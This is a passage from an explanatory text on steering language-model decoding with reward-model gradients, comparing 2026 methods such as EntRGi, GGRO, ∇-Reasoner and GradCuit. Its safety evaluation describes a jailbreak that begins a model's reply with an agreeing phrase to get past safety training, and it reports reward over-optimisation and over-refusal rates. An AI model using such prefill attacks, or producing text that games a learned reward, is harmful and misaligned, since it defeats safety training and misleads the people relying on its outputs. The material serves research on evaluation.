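The added terms are zero at every labelling and make the reward strongly concave, so gradient search finds the unique peak, at about (0.53, 0.41). Rounding gives 10, which has probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. Adding a large enough multiple of these terms makes any smooth reward concave without changing the score of any labelling, but the difficulty is then in the rounding instead of the search.

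No labelling can score higher than the relaxed peak, so the peak still gives an upper bound on the slack. Here the peak is 0.76 and the output 10 scores 0.30, so the slack is at most 0.46. The true slack is 0.1.

If the reward is linear in each label when the others stay fixed, we can round without lowering it by taking one label at a time and choosing the better value given the current values of the rest. Tu and Gimpel's rewards have this property, but they rounded every position at once to its most probable label. For the inference network, this lowered the average reward by 1.20 on parts of speech and raised it on the other two tasks. Such rewards can still have false peaks, where a search stops at an output that isn't the best. For example, suppose there are two labels with values u and v, and 11 scores 2, 00 scores 1 and the other two outputs score 0. The reward is then 1 − u − v + 3uv,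 and a gradient search that starts from (0.2, 0.2) ends at 00.

With an input-concave ReLU network, we can avoid rounding by requiring the outputs in the linear program to be 0 or 1. The problem then has one binary variable per label instead of one per hidden unit. A solver can split it into cases and discard any case whose maximum relaxed score is below the score of the best labelling found so far. If the solver finishes, the decoding slack is zero, but in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially with the number of labels.

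## What happens when language models are decoded with reward gradients?

Reward gradients can make a language model's answers somewhat better than picking the best of a few samples, as long as the language model still writes most of the text. None of the theorems in the earlier sections predicts this. The learned reward is a large network that isn't concave, and its training does little to determine its slopes between words. The systems published in 2026 deal with these problems mainly by changing little at a time, and most also check finished text before accepting a change.

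### How a gradient reaches a word

A reward model for text is usually a language model with an extra output for the score. It first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens are discrete, but the reward is a differentiable function of the embeddings, so we can compute its gradient g with respect to the embedding at any position.

The simplest relaxation gives the reward model the average embedding Σ q_k E_k, where q_k is the language model's probability for token k and E_k is that token's embedding. The slope of the reward with respect to q_k is g·E_k, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the input, and the decoder raises the probability of the tokens with the highest slopes. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average of embeddings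 is usually not the embedding of any real token, so the reward model has to score an input unlike those in its training data.

A straight-through estimate instead gives the reward model a real token, computes the slope there, and updates the probabilities as if the input had been the average. The reward model now scores real text, but the slope can still be wrong. If u = 0 and u = 1 in the photograph reward with the trap stood for two tokens, a straight-through update from 0 would make the better token less likely. Averaging wouldn't help either, since the slope is still negative at u = 0.2.

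Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs:

(1 − w) × average embedding + w × embedding of a sampled token, with w = H/log K.

H is the entropy of the language model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and K is the size of the vocabulary. When the model is nearly certain, the average is already close to a real token. When it is very uncertain, w approaches 1 and the sampled token dominates. The weight works less well in between. For an even choice between two tokens, H is 0.69 and log K is about 11, so w is 0.06 and the reward model receives almost the midpoint of the two embeddings. The argument for the method also assumes that the reward model's values are reliable near real tokens, which doesn't guarantee that its gradients are.

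A decoder can also use the gradient only to suggest tokens. To a first approximation, replacing token i with token j changes the reward by g·(E_j − E_i), so a single gradient computation can rank every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) use such a ranking to choose a token, let the language model continue from it, and score the resulting text. If the gradient is misleading, the suggestion will usually score badly and the decoder can discard it.

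### Staying close to the language model

Following the gradient for a whole response at once tends to produce incoherent text. An earlier method, SEA, updates the logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) for all tokens together, then uses the language model to clean up the result. When Lin and Zhang tested it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, fell from 39.5% to 30.7%.

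Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, also update the logits of the whole response, but they use the result to change only one token at a time. Their gradient steps minimise

−λ r̂(x, y) − log p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives the response and λ sets the weight of the reward. The second term penalises text that the model considers unlikely, which is a practical response to the coverage problem. Each round has four steps:

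1. The language model writes a complete response.
2. Twenty gradient steps adjust the logits, using straight-through estimates.
3. The decoder draws a new first token from the adjusted logits. If it differs from the old one, the language model writes a new continuation.
4. The decoder keeps the new token if the new response has a higher reward, and moves on to the next position.

In the last step, the reward model compares two finished responses, which guards against misleading slopes and bad rounding but not against responses that it overrates.

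In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The language model calculated the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 and concluded that he lost $10,000. The gradient steps replaced the multiplication sign with a plus sign. After one more correction, the model reached the right answer, a profit of $70,000.

Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, intervenes only where the language model's entropy is above a threshold, because earlier studies had found that mistakes are more common there. It generates up to eight versions of the text between one such point and the next, using the gradient to choose the token that starts a new version, and keeps the version with the highest reward. At the threshold used in the safety tests, about one token in ten was chosen with the gradient. The method does not penalise choices that are unlikely under the language model,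 so the output stays close to the language model only because the model generates the rest of the tokens itself.

EntRGi is for diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. Before filling in each token, it takes three gradient steps on the predictions for all remaining blanks. It also has no penalty for unlikely text. It relies instead on taking few steps and on the language model recalculating its predictions each time.

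*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal representations rather than its tokens or logits. It adds a phrase asking the model to solve the problem step by step, and updates the representation of that phrase at a middle layer. The model then writes its answer as usual. The reward is the model's own yes-or-no check of its final answer, which has no gradient, so the method differentiates the log-probability of the response instead. A rejected answer gets a reward of −1, so each update makes the rejected response less likely. Updates stop when the model accepts an answer or after ten. This avoids the unreliable gradients of a reward network, but the updates contain no information about which answer would be better. Only the small number of updates limits drift.

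### Did the answers improve?

Wang and colleagues tested ∇-Reasoner on competition mathematics and measured its gains by counting correct answers, so the gains can't come from exploiting errors in the learned reward. The rewards came from Skywork models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two instruction-tuned language models.

| Model and test | Best of 8 | Most common answer of 8 | ∇-Reasoner |
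|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AMC | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 26.1 | 25.7 | 28.9 |

∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 in all ten comparisons, including those with the base version of Qwen, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Some of these margins mean little on their own. Each AIME test has 30 problems and Wang and colleagues ran it four times, so 0.8 points is one more correct answer out of 120. Winning all ten is more convincing, even though the comparisons share problems and reward models. On AIME 2025, taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, worked better with both Qwen models.

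These scores are evidence about the true target even though no consistency theorem applies. If the 500 problems in MATH-500 are a random sample of the problems we care about, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87% for the true accuracy of the decoder that scored 80.4%. This interval holds however unreliable the reward gradients are.

Lin and Zhang scored two of their tests against correct answers and used separate judges for most of the others. To test safety, they gave the model harmful requests and began its reply with an agreeing phrase, which often gets past safety training. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified each attack as successful or not, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

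| Measure | No guidance | Best of 64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, correct | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

GGRO's clearest gain is in safety, though it refused more harmless requests than best-of-64. The two practically tied on helpfulness, with Gemini preferring GGRO's response in 45.3% of direct comparisons and the best-of-64 response in 44.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and a weaker reward model, GGRO roughly matched best-of-64 on everything except the attacks.

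Tejaswi and colleagues evaluated EntRGi mainly by the reward it optimises, but they also used a separate judge, LMUnit, which scores responses from 1 to 5. They guided Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, and kept the best of four responses with each method. On prompts from RewardBench 2, EntRGi raised the average reward from 2.99 with unguided sampling to 3.91, and the judge's score from 4.15 to 4.25. On RM-Bench, it raised the reward from 5.11 to 5.70, but the judge's score only from 4.02 to 4.04. Guidance also raised the reward of another diffusion model, LLaDA, from 5.34 to 6.40, even though about half of LLaDA's vocabulary had no counterpart in the reward model and so received no gradient.

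Plain averaged embeddings did almost as well as EntRGi, with a reward of 3.95 on RewardBench 2. Reward models apparently work better on these unfamiliar inputs than one might expect. But more gradient steps can increase the reward without improving the text. On RM-Bench, going from one step to five raised the reward from 7.55 to 7.94, averaged over three reward models, and lowered the judge's score from 4.08 to 4.03. The drop was small but occurred with all three reward models.

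Yu and colleagues tested GradCuit on three sets of mathematics and science questions, with five language models and two answer formats. Its accuracy averaged 64.5%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary step-by-step answers. Taking the most common of five sampled answers gave 62.1%, and using the same self-check to choose among five gave 60.1%.

### How much does the gradient contribute?

These systems also restart from promising points, select among candidates and check their answers, and any of these steps could help without a gradient. Lin and Zhang tested this by drawing GGRO's candidate segments from the language model instead of using the gradient to propose them. The success rate of attacks rose from 26% to 38%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 93% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. Those tests had 100 and 210 questions, so each drop amounts to about two questions.

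It makes sense that the gradient helps most against attacks. Once a reply begins with an agreeing phrase, the language model seldom goes on to refuse, so random sampling may never produce a refusal to select. A gradient can lead to tokens that the language model would rarely generate. This also makes over-optimisation easier when the reward model scores such unlikely text wrongly.

For GradCuit, Yu and colleagues removed one component at a time, using one of the two answer formats:

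| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step answer | 60.5% |
| With the added phrase | 62.0% |
| With the phrase and random updates | 64.2% |
| With the phrase and gradient updates | 66.6% |

Random updates stopped by the self-check account for about as much of the gain as the gradient does. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the random steps were much shorter. Each had a total length of 0.001, while the gradient's optimiser initially moves each of many thousands of coordinates by about that much. Some of the last 2.4 points may come from larger steps instead of better directions.

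The evidence for ∇-Reasoner is less direct. The decoder rejected 29% to 40% of new responses because they didn't raise the learned reward, compared with about 66% for a method that draws eight independent responses and keeps the best so far. But ∇-Reasoner also keeps the beginning of a good response when it tries a new continuation, which could lower the rejection rate even without the gradient. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for a version that tries continuations this way without using the gradient.

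### Comparisons at equal cost

Wang and colleagues measure compute mainly in model calls, and ∇-Reasoner makes up to 40% fewer calls than best-of-8. However, they count processing a whole response in parallel as one call, the same as writing a single token. On 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner needed 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8. Its estimated running time on eight GPUs was still similar, at 152 seconds compared with 136 for best-of-8, because GPUs are much more efficient when they process many tokens at once.

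With the same amount of arithmetic, best-of-n could draw about 200 responses instead of eight. Wang and colleagues don't compare the methods using equal amounts of arithmetic, so we don't know which would perform better.

Lin and Zhang come closest to comparing GGRO and best-of-n at equal running time, because they vary the running time of both. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n went from 2 to 48, while the learned reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout the tested range of one to eight versions per segment, although it might also fall beyond that. In the main tests, GGRO took 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions and best-of-64 took 1,293. GGRO was slower on short conversations, at 252 minutes compared with 201.

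EntRGi with one gradient step runs at about the same speed as unguided best-of-4. On 32 prompts, its best response scored lower than best-of-4's with a small reward model (1.77 compared with 1.89) and higher with a larger one (2.64 compared with 2.49). Its average response scored higher with both. The three-step version used in the main experiments runs at about half the speed, so its advantage over best-of-4 took about twice the computing time. These comparisons all use the reward being optimised, so they don't show which method gives better text for the same computing time.

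GradCuit generated 2.4 responses per question on average, while the sampling methods always generated five. This count excludes the gradient computations and the self-checks. GradCuit stops once the model's self-check accepts an answer, and best-of-5 could stop the same way if it used that self-check.

### Sampling from a reward-tilted distribution

Instead of searching for the highest reward, a decoder can sample from a distribution that favours high rewards but stays close to the language model:

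π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) exp(β r̂(x, y)).

This distribution maximises the expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from p, so a larger β gives the reward more influence. Suppose the language model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two responses, and the less likely one has a reward 1 higher. With β = 2, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.45.

Exact sampling from this distribution would keep the coverage constant C small. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can be more than e^β times as likely as under p, which is 7.4 times for β = 2. A typical reward error of 0.01 on the language model's own outputs then becomes an average error of at most 0.027 on the sampled ones. This limits how much the reward model overrates the output on average, but it doesn't show that the output is close to the best one.

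∇-Reasoner proves that if text were continuous, following the gradient of its objective with the right amount of random noise would eventually produce samples from the same distribution, with λ in place of β. Its algorithm works with tokens, takes only 20 gradient steps and adds no noise to them, so the theorem doesn't describe its output. The theorem also concerns only the learned reward, and even an exact sampler would favour any text that reward overrates. The argument for EntRGi is likewise about the learned reward, and GGRO and GradCuit come with no guarantee about either the learned reward or the true one.

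The random rewriting method that Wang and colleagues developed for pre-trained models aims at the tilted distribution without using gradients. The language model writes each proposed revision itself, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The decoder accepts a revision with probability

min(1, exp(β × increase in reward)),

after rescaling the rewards for each prompt. The cancellation requires choosing the place to cut independently of the response. In the algorithm, the cuts fall at the boundaries of blocks, which can move when a revision changes the length of the response. A short run may also end before the samples settle into the target distribution. The method still worked well in practice. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the responses, it raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5. This base model had no instruction training, so it had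 a lot of room to improve.

Lin and Zhang compare GGRO with rejection sampling, which approximates the tilted distribution by drawing complete responses and accepting those with higher rewards more often. The results in the table are for the same 8-billion-parameter models as before, and the times are for 100 prompts.

| Test | Rejection sampling | GGRO |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 47.1% | 26.2% |
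| Helpfulness | 8.57 in 100 minutes | 8.75 in 252 minutes |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.3% in 340 minutes | 94.3% in 274 minutes |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.2% in 567 minutes | 54.0% in 367 minutes |

GGRO was faster and slightly more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, and much better against attacks. For short conversations, rejection sampling was almost as helpful as GGRO and took less than half the time.
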